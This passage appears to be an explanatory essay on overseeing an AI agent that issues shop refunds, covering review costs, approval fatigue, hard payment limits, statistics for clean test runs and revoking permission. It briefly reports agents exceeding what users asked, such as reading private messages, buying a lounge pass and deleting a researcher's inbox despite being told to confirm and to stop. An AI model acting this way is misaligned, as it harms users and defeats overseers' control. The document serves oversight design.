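Knowing when to decline a task may be a separate ability too. In one of the studies that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model on solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while o4-mini rejected 90%. Across three studies, they found no significant correlation between solving tasks and rejecting unsolvable ones, but each study covered only 8 to 11 models, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

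Whether a company can undo an agent's mistake depends mostly on the action and the system, and hardly at all on the agent's skill. A clerk can delete a bad draft, but once a refund reaches the customer, the shop has to ask for the money back. If the shop held all refunds until the evening, it could cancel the bad ones, and the same agent would be safer to leave unsupervised.

### When reviewing every refund pays

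Review costs time, so the shop has to compare that cost with the losses it prevents. Reviewing every refund pays when:

error rate × share of errors caught × cost per error > cost of one review

Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent gets 10% of refunds wrong, a clerk catches 80% of the errors, each error costs $60, and each review costs $3. Review saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × $60 = $4.80 per refund, so it is worth the $3. If the error rate falls to 4%, review saves only $1.92, which is less than it costs. Review breaks even at an error rate of 6.25%.

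Even when the average error rate is 4%, one group of refunds may have enough errors that the clerk should still review it. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 refunds are for whole orders, with an error rate of 2%, and 100 are partial refunds, with an error rate of 22%. Each review costs $3 and saves, on average, $0.96 for a whole-order refund and $10.56 for a partial one. Reviewing only the partial refunds would cost the shop $300 and save $1,056, while reviewing all 1,000 would cost $3,000 and save $1,920.

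The formula leaves out some costs. A clerk may reject correct refunds, customers may dislike waiting, and correcting an error takes time even when the clerk catches it. The shop can add these to the cost of review if they are large.

### When approval becomes a habit

The share of errors that clerks catch is the most doubtful figure in the calculation. A clerk who has approved fifty correct refunds in a row may barely look at the next one. If so, human approval offers little protection, and the shop may not notice because every refund is still recorded as approved by a clerk.

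Anthropic's results support this objection. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

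People did better in a more everyday setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in a session of about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of these seven, or about 68% if we exclude a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people may have welcomed.

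These results would change the shop's calculation considerably:

| Share of errors caught | Saved per refund at a 10% error rate | Saved per refund at a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (invented) | $4.80 | $1.92 |
| 60% (as in Yan's study) | $3.60 | $1.44 |
| 13.6% (as in Anthropic's study) | $0.82 | $0.33 |

At 13.6%, a $3 review would cost more than it saved even if the agent got one refund in ten wrong. Neither study involved refunds, though, and Anthropic's testers had no code of their own at stake. The shop can test how well its own clerks catch errors by planting refunds with known errors among the real ones and making sure the system can't pay the planted ones. The World Economic Forum recommends running such exercises regularly and rotating the approvers.

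One reply to the objection is to ask for approval less often. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may disagree with plans more often, but this at least shows that they don't approve everything out of habit. A clerk who reviews only the partial refunds sees a tenth as many requests, and about one in five of those requests contains an error.

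Giving the person who approves the agent's actions better information should help too. Angelidis and colleagues point out that a "human can only check what is shown". A clerk who sees only "Refund $84?" has to open the records to judge the refund, unless the request also shows the delivery date, the returned item and the relevant policy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the request for approval showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

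Software can also do the first check. Anthropic showed testers 1,053 dangerous commands, and its automated check stopped 937 of them (89%). The check and the testers together would have stopped only six more. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the check the default, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Letting people set rules in advance worked less well than one might expect. Some of Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The few "never" rules worked every time, but overall these participants blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions.

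### Hard limits for rare, severe errors

The review calculation can make a rare disaster look unimportant. Suppose one refund in 100,000 leads to a loss of $20,000, again an invented figure. The average loss is then 20 cents per refund, so a reviewer who caught 80% of such errors would save 16 cents for every $3 spent. By this calculation, review isn't worth the money, but that conclusion depends on the shop knowing how rare the error is and being able to absorb the loss. The shop couldn't afford a trial large enough to distinguish an error rate of one in 100,000 from one in 20,000. The agent might also repeat the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone noticed.

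To deal with such errors, the shop could add fixed rules to the payment system that reject any refund larger than the original payment, any second refund for the same item, and any refund to a different card. The system could also stop issuing refunds once the day's total reaches $2,000. These rules cost almost nothing per refund, and the daily cap limits the loss however the agent fails. The World Economic Forum also recommends spending caps and stricter limits on actions that can't be undone.

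The software has to enforce the rules because an agent may not follow an instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives a sensible order for the checks, in which the software first blocks prohibited actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person.

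### Why 300 clean runs are needed

Before the shop lets the agent pay refunds without review, it needs evidence that serious errors are rare. If the agent made a serious error in 1% of runs, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of completing 300 runs without one, or about 4.9%. So if it does complete 300 clean runs, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The number of clean runs needed is:

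N = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate to rule out)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of clean runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. Much shorter trials prove little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that after ten clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%.

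Even a good agent can fail this test. One that makes a serious error in only 0.1% of runs has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one in 299 runs. Allowing for one failure takes 473 runs, and allowing for two takes 628. *CORE-RL* (2026) finds the same pattern with a looser standard, where ruling out a 5% failure rate with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

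The tester has to choose the number of runs and permitted failures in advance. If they restart the count after every failure without changing the agent, even an agent with a 1% failure rate will eventually pass, after about 1,900 runs on average.

The runs must also be independent and resemble the job, so the tester should use 300 different, typical requests instead of repeating a few. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* adds that a record of approved actions measures the failure rate with a reviewer present, while the company needs the rate without one. The shop can get closer to that rate by grading the agent's proposals as they stood before any clerk saw or corrected them.

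A failure rate just below 1% would still mean almost ten serious errors in every 1,000 refunds, so the hard limits have to stay after the agent passes. With the invented figures, if the agent passes the 300-run test on ordinary whole-order refunds, the shop could let it pay them alone. A clerk would review partial refunds, and the payment system would block anything beyond the hard limits.

### Taking permission back

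Test results apply only to the agent tested. Feng and colleagues would require a developer to renew a certificate after any change to the agent or its environment, with a faster procedure for minor updates. Tuan and Sanyal propose that any change to the model, the code or the formal description of the business and its rules should void the certificate.

The shop should decide in advance which tests each change requires. After rewording one tool's description, it could rerun the tasks that use the tool and the checks for prohibited actions. After changing the model, it should repeat the 300 runs and a short trial alongside staff, with a clerk approving every refund in the meantime. A new tool that changes customers' bank details would need separate permission, even if the agent had paid refunds alone for a year.

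Some changes are harder to notice. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points to agents that rewrite their own prompts and memory while they work. It adds that a permission can become inappropriate even if the agent stays the same. For example, fraudsters might learn that the agent pays any refund under $100 without review and start sending it false claims for $99.

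The shop therefore has to keep checking after it grants permission. Suppose a clerk examines 50 randomly chosen unattended refunds each week, and the software sends all refunds back for approval if the clerk finds two or more serious errors. If the serious error rate has risen to 5%, this check has about a 72% chance of catching the change in any given week. If the rate is still 1%, it will raise a false alarm in about 9% of weeks.

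In both *The Digital Apprentice* and *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, an agent automatically loses permission when its results get worse. In *The Digital Apprentice*, regaining it requires new evidence and a person's decision. Making permission harder to regain than to lose is sensible for the shop, because a false alarm leads to some extra reviews, while a missed problem can go on costing money until someone notices.

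The World Economic Forum also recommends testing, before the agent goes live, that staff can pause it and revoke its access. The shop should make sure enough clerks still know how to handle refunds themselves, or it may have to choose between keeping a faulty agent running and leaving customers without refunds.
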